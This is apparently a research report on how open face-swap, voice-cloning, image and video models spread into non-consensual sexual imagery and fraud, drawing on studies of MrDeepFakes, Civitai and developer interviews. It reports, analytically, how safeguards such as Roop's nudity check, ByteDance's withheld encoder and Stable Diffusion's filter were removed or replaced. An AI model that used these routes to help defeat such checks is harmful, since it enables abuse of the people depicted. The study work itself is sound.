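In October and November 2023, Han and colleagues collected the public pages of MrDeepFakes, which was then the largest open site for sexual deepfakes and has since closed. It held 42,986 videos with more than 1.5 billion views in total. To learn how members made the videos, the researchers read 25 guides and tutorial threads containing 1,229 posts. They also followed 936 GitHub links from the forum, which led to 141 repositories.

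| Repositories linked from the forum | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 141 |
| Connected to an academic paper | 60 |
| Forks of another repository | 35 |
| Forks of DeepFaceLab | 13 |
| Forks of Roop | 9 |
| Tools that need little or no target data | 17 |

The rows overlap, since a fork of Roop is also a fork and a tool that needs little data.

According to Han and colleagues, members made most of the site's videos with DeepFaceLab or faceswap. The main DeepFaceLab guide had 2 million views. The program's maintainer, whose account carried a "Developer" badge, also appeared to be active on the forum, as did several coauthors on the academic paper about the program. That paper described visual-effects artists as the program's typical users and did not discuss sexual imagery. The overlap between the tool's developers and the community misusing it is the strongest link between code and abuse in the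 face-swap family.

Roop's link to sexual deepfakes is more recent and somewhat weaker. Forum members praised it for simple videos but complained about its results when something covered the face or the angle was difficult. A moderator had written a guide to it, which the forum recommended to newcomers. The researchers finished collecting posts in November 2023, so makers of sexual deepfakes had adopted Roop within 186 days of its release. The guide shows that people wanted to use the program this way, but not when the first person was victimized.

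Cheap tools also changed the market for custom videos. Sellers asked an average of $87.50, and moderators warned buyers that videos under about $50 would be poor. Roop and similar programs could handle simple jobs, but buyers who wanted difficult scenes still paid someone with skill and thousands of images. One buyer said he sent a seller "just a few photos" and received a video of his partner. The study does not identify the program the seller used.

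There is much less evidence on fraud. A live face-swap suits impersonation because the impersonator can answer a victim's questions during a video call. IEEE Spectrum mentioned reports of fraud and identity theft involving deepfakes as early as 2019, but it did not connect them to a repository. Deep-Live-Cam has 98,186 stars, but stars don't measure use. Even confirming that a fraud involved a live face-swap would not identify the tool, since InsightFace now sells the same ability in a closed app. An investigator would need the criminal's computer, messages or payment records to identify it.

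### What a check inside editable code can do

Like any filter that runs on the user's own machine, Roop's nudity check could be bypassed. Han and colleagues found that seven of the nine Roop forks linked from the forum did so, including Rope, which had a more convenient interface. Forum members had also found ways around the safeguards of three of the nine single-photo or low-data tools whose developers described them as safe for work.

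The seven out of nine figure shows that the check failed against the people it was meant to stop. Only one of them needed the skill to defeat it, because the others could then find a fork without it. The figure can't be generalized to all of Roop's forks, since these repositories came from a forum where people specifically wanted to make sexual videos, and many of the other forks are probably unmodified copies that nobody ever ran.

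A nudity check can still stop someone who downloads the official version, tries it on a sexual video and gives up, but nobody has measured how many people do. Deep-Live-Cam, the most popular program in this line, still listed a nudity-detection library among its components in November 2026. A nudity check doesn't prevent fraud such as impersonating a manager on a video call, because the call contains no nudity.

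Developers of such software had discussed this problem before Roop existed. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 11 developers, moderators and users of an unnamed open-source deepfake project. The researchers chose the project because it took a public stand against non-consensual pornography, so it probably represents the more conscientious end of the field.

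The project's leaders had considered a pornography filter and decided against it. One argued that if he built restrictions into the program, somebody would fork it, and everyone would move to a version with no ethical rules or moderators. Another participant thought a filter would still stop many people, because those who wanted pornography were interested in the result, not how the software worked, and only very good programmers could remove the filter.

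Roop's history supports the leader's point about forks. It does not settle the disagreement, because the second participant was talking about people who would never find a specialist forum. But he overlooked that one very good programmer can fork the code and remove the filter for everyone.

The interviewees often reasoned from the principle that free software may be used for any purpose, which its supporters call Freedom 0. The leaders had released the project under the GNU General Public License, which protects that freedom, and they now felt the licence left them unable to restrict anything. Widder and colleagues point out that the leaders had chosen this licence themselves. By the time of the interviews, they could no longer change it because they would have needed the consent of many anonymous contributors.

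Other developers compared the program to paint or to Photoshop and placed the responsibility entirely on the user. Several said that deepfakes would have spread with or without them. These arguments can make developers feel obliged to do less, but they are hard to apply consistently. If a tool's design didn't affect its use, developers would have had no reason to fear that a filter would drive users away.

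Instead, the leaders refused to help people make pornography and banned those who asked for advice on it. One called this the best form of control available to them. But one leader sometimes saw from crash reports that people were using the program for pornography, and he ignored this because the reports helped him improve the software.

Google had removed the project from its search results and GitHub had put it behind a login page. One leader said the project's public statements were a response to this outside pressure. The interviews are self-reports from a single community, so they can't show how common such motives are, but they suggest that a host can change how developers behave without deleting anything.

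Members of the MrDeepFakes forum complained that faceswap's developers would not acknowledge sexual uses, and they praised DeepFaceLab's developer for having no such objection. Members also answered 80.6% of technical questions on the forum, half of them within 3.4 hours. Refusing to help may have reduced discussion of sexual uses in faceswap's own community, but this response rate suggests that people who were turned away could get the same help on MrDeepFakes, often on the same day.

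A restriction on Google's servers caused these users more trouble. Many had trained their fakes on Google Colab, which lends out computing power, partly for free. Google banned deepfake training there in May 2022. Members soon shared workarounds, but they also reported disconnected sessions, and some were still getting errors in July 2024. Han and colleagues conclude that such changes make abuse harder but do not end it. The effect would be smaller for single-photo tools, which need no training and therefore much less borrowed computing power.

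## How voice cloning spread by rebuilding published methods

Face-swap programs spread mostly because people copied published code and weights. Voice cloning often spread more slowly because people had to rebuild the systems from published descriptions. Google and Microsoft, for example, each described a cloning system in a research paper but did not release the trained model, and outsiders then built their own versions.

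### Why the encoder matters

Conventional text-to-speech software needs several hours of studio recordings to learn a single voice. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, presented a Google system that could imitate a new speaker from a clip of a few seconds. It consists of three networks. The speaker encoder, *E*, turns a recording into a list of 256 numbers that describes the voice. The speech generator, *S*, combines this list with a text and produces a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment. The waveform generator, *V*, converts the chart into audio:

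new speech = *V*(*S*(text, *E*(recording)))

The encoder does the same job as the face-recognition network in the newer face-swap programs. Google's researchers trained the encoder to tell speakers apart, using 1.6-second clips from thousands of people. They adjusted it until it produced similar lists of numbers for clips of the same person and dissimilar lists for clips of different people. Because the encoder does not produce speech, its training recordings could be noisy and did not need transcripts.

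After training on enough people, the encoder can also describe the voice of someone who wasn't in the training data. The generator receives no other information about the target, so if the encoder gives two people nearly the same description, their cloned voices will be nearly the same, however natural they sound.

Jia and colleagues measured this by training encoders on different collections of speakers. Listeners rated how closely each clone resembled the real person, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers tested whether a separate speaker-recognition program could match the clones to the right people.

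| Speakers used to train the encoder | Similarity rating | Recognition error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 2.23 | 16.60% |
| 2,400 | 2.43 | 11.95% |
| 8,400 | 2.54 | 10.14% |
| 18,000 | 3.03 | 5.08% |

For comparison, two genuine recordings of the same person scored 4.33, and recordings of two different people of the same gender scored 1.83. Increasing the number of speakers from 1,200 to 18,000 closed just over a third of the gap between the weakest clones and a genuine recording.

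The number of speakers is probably not the only reason. The last row used Google's private collection of 36 million voice-search clips, all from English speakers in the United States, while the 8,400 speakers came from public collections that include other languages. The encoder in the first row was also a smaller network.

The length of the target's clip mattered less. In another test, similarity was 2.85 with one second of speech, 3.31 with three and 3.18 with ten, so a short voicemail greeting would work about as well with this system as a longer recording.

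The researchers named impersonation as a risk and checked whether software could distinguish the clones from real voices. They gave a recognition program samples of ten real voices and their ten clones, and it sorted new clips among the 20 voices with an error rate of 2.86%. They concluded that the clones weren't good enough to be confused with the real speakers. This result offers limited reassurance because the program had a sample of every clone for comparison, which someone answering a phone call would not have.

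### A student rebuilds Google's system

Google published audio samples but neither code nor weights. In *Real-time Voice Cloning*, a master's thesis at the University of Liège, Jemine (2019) described what he believed was the first public version of the system. Google's paper appeared in June 2018, and Wan (2019), in *Clone a Voice in Five Seconds With This AI Toolbox*, reports that Jemine opened his repository in June 2019, so a public substitute took about 12 months to appear. His trained models were available to download by August 2019, according to the project's documentation, *Real-Time Voice Cloning* (2019).

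Jemine wrote the encoder himself and adapted the other two parts from open versions that other programmers had published. He had no access to Google's private recordings, but Google's comparison of training sets showed which public recordings worked best, and he chose the combination with 8,400 speakers. He trained his encoder for 1 million steps, compared with Google's 50 million. He also questioned one of the paper's design choices and asked Google's researchers about it, and they agreed that the difference should have little effect.

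Jemine's encoder had a recognition error of 4.5%, less than half of what Google reported for the same public data. He doubted that the two figures were comparable, because Google had not explained how it calculated its figure. His cloned speech had some unnatural pauses, and an early prototype failed on some uncommon voices.

He also built a graphical interface from the start, because he wanted people to be able to clone voices on consumer hardware with "little data, time and effort". The toolbox was much easier to use than a research paper, but users still needed a graphics card and enough technical skill to install Python packages and type a few commands.

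Wan counted over 6,000 stars and 700 forks for Jemine's project by 3 September 2019. Jemine had a full-time job by then and warned that he could not maintain the project as much as he wished. The project had 8,767 forks by October 2024, according to the record of CorentinJ's *Real-Time Voice Cloning*, and 9,412 in 2026, according to Good First Issue's *CorentinJ/Real-Time-Voice-Cloning*. Google's decision to keep its code private delayed a public version by about a year but didn't prevent one from becoming popular.

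### Rebuilding VALL-E

Microsoft's VALL-E removed the need for a separate speaker encoder. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how it uses an existing audio codec, a program that compresses and restores sound. The codec turns each second of speech into 75 steps of eight codes, so a three-second clip becomes 1,800 codes. VALL-E is a language model that predicts these codes instead of words. It receives the clip's codes and the text to be spoken, and predicts the codes that would follow if the same person went on to read that text. The codec then converts the predicted codes into sound.

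The clip's codes carry the speaker's voice and some of the mood and background noise. Listeners rated VALL-E's clones 0.93 points more similar to the real speaker than the best earlier system's.

With this design, an outsider rebuilding the system could use the same public codec and recordings as Microsoft, but still had to train the language model. Microsoft trained its own on 60,000 hours of English speech from over 7,000 speakers, at least 100 times as much as earlier systems used. It released neither the code nor the trained model. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* describes its page as a research demonstration and recommends that any real-world version include a way to confirm the speaker's consent and a detector for synthetic speech.

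enhuiz (2023) began the first rebuild, a repository titled *VALL-E*, on 11 January 2023, six days after Microsoft's paper. Two days later it had the code for training both parts of the language model, but a trained model was still on the to-do list. Anyone using that code would have needed data, computing power and time before they could clone anyone's voice.

Trained weights took months longer to appear. Plachtaa (2023) published them in *VALL-E X* on 14 August 2023, 221 days after the VALL-E paper, and credited another programmer's open training code. The project was based on Microsoft's VALL-E X, a version of VALL-E that can also make a person's voice speak another language. Slator's *Microsoft VALL-E X Voice Replicator* places that version's demonstration about two months after the original VALL-E, so a substitute for VALL-E X took roughly five months to appear.

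Plachtaa's version could clone a voice from a clip of 3 to 10 seconds in English, Chinese or Japanese. It had a graphical interface and online demonstrations, and it ran on modest hardware. People who rebuild a published method can leave out the safety advice that came with it. Microsoft had recommended a consent check, but Plachtaa's instructions invited users to clone "any person, character or even your own voice".

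The rebuild may not have been as good as the original. Plachtaa compared it with another open model but not with Microsoft's own. *VALL-E Revisited* (2024), an attempt to train VALL-E on smaller datasets, reports that this kind of system is difficult to implement, partly because a model's success at predicting codes was a poor guide to its overall performance. That makes it hard for a team to know whether its training is working. Microsoft also kept improving its own system. Ten months after Plachtaa's release, *VALL-E 2* (2024) reported speech on a par with human recordings in two standard tests. The 221 days are therefore the time until people could download a system that did the same job, perhaps less well.

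### MegaTTS 3 without its encoder

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released the code and most of the weights for its voice model *MegaTTS 3* on 22 March 2025. It tried to prevent everyone from cloning voices with the model by leaving out the weights of the encoder that turns a new recording into a form the model can use. The company said it did this for security reasons.

People who downloaded MegaTTS 3 could use the voices that ByteDance had already processed. To add another, they had to submit a clip of less than 24 seconds, which ByteDance would check for safety problems before publishing the processed file for that voice. Everything else ran on the user's computer, but ByteDance could still refuse a voice at this step, much as it could if it offered the step through a paid interface.

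Someone outside the company then supplied an encoder. *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning*, a public demonstration, credits this unofficial encoder with restoring the missing function. Upload times on a Hugging Face copy show that the encoder was circulating by about July 2025, so ByteDance's restriction lasted about four months or less. The people running the demonstration thought the result worked well for some purposes but was "by no means the best voice cloning solution". This suggests that users had better options by then, so the restriction may have prevented little cloning even while it lasted.

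Outsiders had much less to rebuild with ByteDance's system than with VALL-E, because they already had the trained speech generator and needed only one more component. Withholding a component can still be worthwhile if it is hard to replace, but a developer should estimate how long it would take to replace that component rather than the whole system.

### VibeVoice after its withdrawal

Microsoft published VibeVoice on 25 August 2025. The model can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers, and it can copy voices from recordings. Eleven days later, Microsoft announced that people had used it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and that the company had removed the code (*VibeVoice*, 2025). Microsoft didn't describe the misuse or say whether it had hurt anyone.

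The dated log in *VibeVoice*, a fork by brenth82 (2025), records a community backup on 4 September, after Microsoft took the original offline and one day before its public explanation. The entry for 6 September lists unofficial code for further training as planned. The usual delay before a substitute appears hardly applies here, because nobody had to rebuild anything. Microsoft stopped maintaining the program, but other people kept it available and planned to extend it.

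Microsoft's withdrawal was also incomplete. According to the fork's log, Microsoft removed the models as well as the code, but its *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face still offered the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter version in 2026. Either Microsoft put them back or it never removed them. A larger speech model, dated 26 August in the log, no longer appears in Microsoft's list.

Microsoft also changed its explanation. In December 2025, documentation from Microsoft (2025) still described the repository as disabled until the company was confident about it, which suggested that the code might return. Microsoft later wrote only that it had removed the code.

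Microsoft restricted cloning from the start in its next speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, released on 3 December 2025. The model came with a fixed set of voices in a processed format, partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and anyone who wanted a custom voice had to contact the team. This is close to ByteDance's approach, although Microsoft had seen what happened to an unrestricted release.

The restriction does not seem to have deterred many users. In 2026 the Hugging Face collection showed about 649,000 downloads for the restricted model and 35,100 for the older one. The restricted model is also smaller and faster and still has official code, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Still, judging by these figures, many people who want synthetic speech don't need to copy a particular person's voice, in which case a developer can withhold cloning and still serve most of its audience.

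### How long each restriction lasted

| System | What the developer held back or withdrew | What others made available | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2018 system | Code and weights | Jemine's toolbox, June 2019 | About 12 months |
| VALL-E | Code and weights | Training code, 11 January 2023 | 6 days |
| VALL-E | Code and weights | Trained weights, 14 August 2023 | 221 days |
| VALL-E X | Code and weights | Trained weights, 14 August 2023 | About 5 months |
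| MegaTTS 3 | Encoder weights | Unofficial encoder, by about July 2025 | About 4 months or less |
| VibeVoice | Code, after publication | Community backup, 4 September 2025 | Before Microsoft's notice |

The times get shorter down the table, except for the VALL-E training code, which came without a trained model. This doesn't prove that rebuilders became faster. They had less to replace in the last two cases, and popular projects are more likely than failed ones to leave dated records. The table also leaves out any system that nobody managed to rebuild.

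By 2026, the more important change was that some developers no longer withheld cloning. In January, the programmer Simon Willison recorded himself reading a page from his website, then used Qwen3-TTS, an open model, to generate speech from a different text in his voice. He warned that cloning was now available to anyone with a suitable graphics card. *FireRedTTS3*, another open release, advertises cloning in 24 languages. A developer can still limit its own model by withholding the encoder, but someone who only wants to copy a voice can download a different model.

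### Singing voices and shared voice files

Jemine distinguishes voice cloning, which turns text into speech, from voice conversion, which replaces the voice in an existing recording with someone else's. Conversion suits music because a singer can supply the melody, timing and emotion, and the software only has to replace the voice. Two open voice conversion programs, so-vits-svc and RVC, became popular with people making unofficial cover songs.

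Users of these programs typically train a model on recordings of one singer and can then share the resulting file. As with the libraries of image adapters, one person trains a voice and others download it from an online collection. Because a target's voice can circulate separately from the program, removing the program from a host would leave the voice files in place.

Most cover songs are not fraud, although the singer may object to them. But the same technique could help an impersonator. If the software runs fast enough, the caller can answer unexpected questions in the cloned voice by speaking normally, without typing each reply.

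### What is known about harm

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received robocalls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The person who made the recording used a commercial cloning service, so keeping model weights private would not have prevented the calls. The relevant safeguard would have been a check on whose voice a customer could copy.

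A commercial service has accounts and payment records, which can help investigators connect a recording to a customer. A program on someone's own computer leaves no such records with a company. Cases in which the software is known will therefore tend to involve commercial tools, even if open ones are just as common in fraud, so these cases don't show that criminals mostly use commercial services.

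An ordinary scam call leaves even less evidence. Suppose a man gets a call from someone who sounds like his daughter and asks for money. He can report what the caller said and how much he sent, but he probably has no recording. He may not know whether the voice was synthetic or an actor's on a bad line, let alone which program produced it. The lag between release and harm is therefore unknown for Jemine's toolbox and the VALL-E rebuild, even though their release dates are clear. Calculating it would require a case that connects a victim to one of these programs.

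Counts based on news reports cannot give a rate of voice fraud or show which software was responsible. The deepfake incidents that Abraham and colleagues analysed averaged nearly four news reports each, and they include video and images as well as voices. Such a collection will include a robocall about a presidential election but often miss a fraud that takes a few thousand dollars from a family.

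Abraham and colleagues also describe how a weakly supported claim about fraud can look like a finding. In 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline referred to the post as a study: "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". The claim may well be true, despite the weak support.

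## How image and video models spread by fine-tuning

Google's and Microsoft's voice systems spread only after outsiders had trained their own versions. From August 2022, image generators could spread without that delay, because the developers of Stable Diffusion published weights that ran on an ordinary gaming computer. Anyone could fine-tune the model to add a face it drew badly, and within weeks this took only a handful of photographs.

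| Date | Event | Days from public release |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2022 | OpenAI's paper on DALL-E 2 | −131 |
| 10 August 2022 | Stable Diffusion weights offered to researchers | −12 |
| About 17 August 2022 | Leak, and sexual fakes of celebrities | About −5 |
| 22 August 2022 | Public release, version 1.4 | 0 |
| 8 October 2022 | DreamBooth runs in 8 GB of graphics memory | 47 |
| 20 October 2022 | Runway publishes version 1.5 | 59 |

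### Twelve days between researchers and the public

DALL-E 2 could turn a sentence into a realistic picture, but OpenAI did not release the weights. It also filtered the training images, blocked prompts that named famous people and banned users who kept trying them. In *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew wrote that they knew of no clear case of anyone using DALL-E 2 to make particularly offensive pictures by the autumn of 2022.

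Stability AI, a London start-up, released Stable Diffusion in stages. On 10 August, ActuIA reports, it announced that about 1,000 researchers would get the model. By then, more than 10,000 beta testers were already making 1.7 million images a day, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. The researchers had to request the weights, which the team said was meant to prevent misuse, according to 80 Level's *Developers of Stable Diffusion Release the AI's Code*. The research licence prohibited them from sharing the file. Rombach and Esser (2022), in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, replaced that licence with an open one dated 22 August.

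By then the weights had leaked. Casper and colleagues put the leak a few days before the public release, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* gives 17 August as the date when 4chan users had the model and were making sexual fakes of celebrities. The entry relies on a single TechCrunch article and gives one date for both the leak and the abuse, so the exact day is uncertain. If it is about right, the abuse started a week after the research stage began and before the public release.

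A leak was likely with so many recipients. If each of 1,000 researchers independently had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the file on, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63% (1 − 0.999^1,000). The security of a staged release that hands out the weights depends on the least careful recipient. The beta testers couldn't leak the weights because they only sent prompts.

The public version of Stable Diffusion was 1.4, which Stability AI described in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* as a few training steps beyond the version 1.3 that researchers had received. People with the leaked file had therefore probably lost little by not waiting for the release. The company included a classifier that removed unwanted images and said users could readily adjust its settings; they could also switch it off. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted that people quickly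 built versions without the filter and shared sexual images, some of real people, on 4chan and Reddit.

Stability AI's website let people generate pictures without programming from the start, but the company controlled that service. Casper and colleagues wrote that autumn that using the unfiltered model didn't require knowing how to code either, so it had become easy to use within weeks of its release.

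The 12 days between the research stage and the public release left little time to learn from the first group. Kamachee and colleagues also found no report that the beta tests had included attempts to make intimate images of real people. In September, Anna Eshoo, a member of Congress from California, asked the White House to act against this and similar "unsafe" releases, if necessary through export controls. In her letter, which Vote Smart preserves, she wrote that Stability AI knew or should have known what would happen. Export controls might have affected a later model, but version 1.4 was already on computers all over the world.

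### Two developers and one version 1.5

Patrick Esser of Runway, a company that makes AI video tools, and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work on Stable Diffusion. Stability AI supplied much of the computing power but did not own the model outright. Runway itself published the next version on Hugging Face on 20 October, the date of early entries in the change log of RunwayML's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* (2022).

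Stability AI asked for the upload to be removed. In the thread *Report : Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee, julien-c, announced that Stability AI regarded the upload as a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive replied in the thread that there had been no breach and thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation". Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request, and the comments suggest they did so on the day of the upload.

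Several commenters believed that Stability AI had been holding back version 1.5 until it could make sexual deepfakes harder to produce. They may be right, but the removal request concerned only ownership. Another commenter quoted the licence, which gives every recipient a perpetual and irrevocable right to distribute the model and anything derived from it. Stability AI did not explain in the thread why it gave up, so the licence may or may not have been the reason, but in practice the partner most willing to publish had set the release date for all of them.

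Runway's chief executive pointed out that the research and code behind Stable Diffusion had been public since 2021. Calling it a "copycat" is therefore somewhat unfair, because the method was available before DALL-E 2. Stability AI did credit OpenAI's model as one of its influences, and DALL-E 2's success probably made the project easier to fund.

Version 1.5 outlasted the dispute. More than two years later it still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face.

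### DreamBooth brings in private faces

The released model could depict film stars because the web is full of captioned photographs of them, but it could not depict a private person from their name. Kamachee and colleagues report that early sexual misuse mostly involved celebrities.

DreamBooth removed that limit when it reached users in September 2022. It fine-tunes an image model on three to five pictures of one subject. Suppose a family has four photographs of its dog. The software pairs them with an invented word and adjusts the model until that word produces this particular dog. The family can then generate pictures of the dog on a beach or in a spacesuit. The same process works with photographs of a classmate, and a school yearbook or a social media account has enough of them.

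Outsiders did much of the work that let DreamBooth run on consumer graphics cards. According to Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI*, an open version took 12 days to appear, and its hardware requirements fell by 79% over the next 25 days. On 8 October they fell again, to 8 GB of graphics memory, when consumer cards had between 6 and 12 GB. Two engineers unconnected with the DreamBooth team made most of these improvements, with help from a third. One was in India and another worked for Amazon. As with voice cloning, outsiders could build on a published method, but here they also had a trained model to start from.

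### The arithmetic of an adapter

The original DreamBooth adjusts the whole model, so each new person requires another file of several gigabytes, which is awkward to store and slow to share. An adapter file is much smaller because it holds only the thin grids *B* and *A*, not the fixed weights *W*.

The saving is greatest for large grids. One of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, which is the width of the thin grids, *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, so the training has to find

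4,096 × 16 + 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers

or one for every 128 in *W*. More generally, a grid of *n* by *n* needs 2*rn* numbers at rank *r* instead of *n*², which is a fraction of 2*r*/*n*. If each number takes two bytes, the addition to this grid occupies about 0.26 megabytes, compared with 34 for the grid itself. Training also needs less memory, because the software keeps several working values for every number it adjusts and none of these for the frozen ones.

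The drawback is that *BA* can change *W* in only 16 independent directions. This is usually enough for one face, since the base model can already draw skin, hair and light, and the adapter only has to add what is particular to the person. This limit also makes an adapter depend heavily on its base model. Stable Diffusion 2, whose developer had filtered sexual images out of the training data, attracted far fewer sexual variants than the versions before and after it.

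Users can add several adapters to the same model:

*W* + *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂

One adapter might contain an actor's face and another a style of oil painting, but the second could instead be for explicit poses. A host that inspects each file separately would then find an ordinary portrait adapter and a sexual adapter that depicts no particular person, although together they produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

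### 34,439 models of real people

Civitai opened in November 2022, and someone uploaded a model tagged "Celebrity" in its first month. Hawkins and two colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute collected the records of every model with that tag up to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, which had been downloaded 14,908,183 times in total, and 80% were tagged as LoRA adapters. The researchers relied on names, tags and descriptions and did not generate any images.

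They also took a closer look at a smaller group. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name, dropped those that hardly anyone used, and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. About 2,080 of these were for making pictures of identifiable people. The study's best-known numbers come from different parts of this work:

| Finding | Where it comes from |
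|---|---|
| Almost 35,000 models, almost 15 million downloads | All Civitai models tagged "Celebrity" |
| 96% depict women | The roughly 2,080 models identified by hand |
| As few as 20 images | Uploaders' descriptions and guidance on Civitai |
| 15 minutes | A video tutorial that assumes 24 GB of graphics memory |

The 96% does not strictly apply to all 34,439 models, but other evidence in the study also suggests that most of them depict women. Among the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted women and one a man. Of the "Celebrity" models, 6,883 were tagged female and 99 male, although most had neither tag. The 15 minutes is the least reliable figure because it comes from a tutorial maker's advertisement, and 24 GB requires an expensive gaming card. Even if the real time were several hours, one person could make an adapter in an evening.

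Uploaders' tags do not establish how many of the models were for sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy", 77 models "nude" and 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a good reason not to advertise that purpose. But many people may want an actor's face for something harmless, such as a film poster.

A few uploaders contributed much of the collection. One person uploaded 975 models, while almost half of the 2,804 uploaders contributed only one each. Money does not explain the uploads well, since tips for all these models came to about $1,500, or roughly four cents a model.

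The number of new models jumped in August 2024, when the German company Black Forest Labs released Flux, a more realistic image generator. By December, 44.3% of the new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted identifiable people. Across the hand-checked group, the share was 29% for Flux and 7.3% for Stable Diffusion. Hawkins attributes the jump to Flux's quality and to how cheaply users could customise it. The timing supports this, but the comparison is rough because the Stable Diffusion models had accumulated over two years and included many early experiments. Most adapters are unrelated to real people. Civitai reported that its users trained 446,000 adapters on the site in 2024.

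### What 15 million downloads leave out

The average "Celebrity" model had 433 downloads, but the top 100 had more than 14,000 each. These 100 made up 0.3% of the models and almost 10% of the downloads. A large share of the activity therefore targeted a few famous women, and the total is a poor measure of how many victims or images there were.

The most serious gap is that public adapter libraries will contain mostly celebrities even if most victims are not famous. Someone who trains an adapter on photographs of a colleague has little reason to upload it, because strangers would not recognise her and publication would create evidence. Hawkins found some exceptions, including a woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

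### Ordering an adapter for a few dollars

People who could not make an adapter could pay someone else to do it. Civitai ran a feature called Bounties, in which a user described what they wanted, offered a reward in the site's currency and chose a winner from the entries. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers the 4,847 requests that were public between October 2023 and January 2025. Users had awarded a prize in 84% of them.

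The researchers classified a request as explicit if Civitai had given any of its example images an adult rating. A language model then sorted the other requests by theme and looked for real people in both groups, and a person checked every match.

| Requests | Number | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| For LoRA adapters | 2,984 | 62% |
| For finished images | 1,475 | 30% |
| For depictions of real people | 323 | 6.7% |
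| For depictions of real people, with explicit content | 24 | 0.5% |

Requests for sexual material of any kind rose to more than half of the weekly total by September 2024, but very few openly asked for explicit images of a real person. The count of 24 such requests is probably too low. The language model would not process very explicit pictures, so the researchers gave it only the titles and descriptions of requests that contained them, and it would have missed a real woman who appeared only in an example image.

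Whether a request is explicit also matters less for an adapter than for a picture, because a buyer can take an adapter that produces non-sexual portraits of an actress and combine it at home with one that produces sexual images. Of the 323 requests for real people, 289 were for women.

Buyers paid an average of $6.00 for explicit requests and $5.30 for the others, though some arranged further payments in the comments. Sellers on MrDeepFakes had asked an average of $87.50 for one custom video. Unlike a video, an adapter can keep producing new pictures indefinitely.

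Civitai banned requests for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued. The site was supposed to show a notice on them that only non-sexual images were allowed, with a way for the person depicted to ask for removal. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-explicit requests and 58% (14 of 24) of the explicit ones. With so few explicit requests, the difference may be partly chance. Consent was even harder to check. Three users said they wanted pictures of themselves, and one said, after others had objected, that the woman in his examples was his wife. Civitai extended its ban to all models of real people in May 2025.

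### Wan and the other video models

By then the same pattern had begun with video. Kamachee and colleagues compared ten families of open-weight video models, each with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. Since nobody records what people generate at home, the researchers counted search results for each model's name in three general and three sexual forums on Reddit, on Civitai, and on a site that keeps copies of models removed from Civitai. They divided each family's share of the sexual results by its share of the ordinary ones, so a ratio of 2 means that its share of the sexual results is twice as large.

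| Family | Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan (Alibaba) | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | No data |
| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that all four families are disproportionately used for sexual content. Their numbers clearly support this only for Wan, the one family with a ratio above 1 in every column. LTX-Video's ratio is far below 1 in two columns and far above 1 in the third, which suggests that the result depends mostly on which column one uses.

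Search results are a crude measure. A Reddit post may be counted even if it only complains about a model or asks how to install it. A search for "Stable Video Diffusion" may also return posts about Stable Diffusion, the image generator. The researchers had to use sexual content in general as a stand-in for NCII, although much of it may show invented people. Most sites they looked at did not provide usable counts. The shares cover only the ten chosen families, so they cannot be used to compare open models with closed ones.

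Cui and colleagues avoided several of these problems by starting with the abusive videos. For each of the 8,203 videos from the 4chan board, they ran five random frames through a commercial detector that predicts which model made an image, and used the majority result. Wan accounted for 61.0% of the videos of celebrities and 70.7% of the videos of other people. Tencent's Hunyuan was second, with 7.3% overall.

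Wan's lead over Hunyuan is probably real, because it was large in both the frame detector's and the search engine's results, and the two methods should have different errors. Still, the detector's guesses are not proof, and the procedure assigns a model even when the evidence is weak. It is less clear that Wan is especially suited to abuse, since it accounted for 90.6% of the ordinary videos in the Civitai comparison and 94.1% of the sexual ones. People who make abusive videos seem to choose largely the same open model as everyone else.

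### One photograph instead of an adapter

Wan's larger share among people who are not famous fits a change in how these systems receive a face. Let *G* be the generator, with its weights written first. With an adapter, the person's likeness is part of the weights:

picture = *G*(*W* + *BA*, text)

An editing or image-to-video model takes the photograph as an input instead:

picture or video = *G*(*W*, text, photograph)

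The developers trained such a model on many examples in which it had to preserve what a source picture showed while changing or animating the rest. Someone can therefore make a grandfather's portrait smile by supplying the portrait and a short instruction, without training anything. Face-swap programs and voice cloning had already stopped requiring users to train a model.

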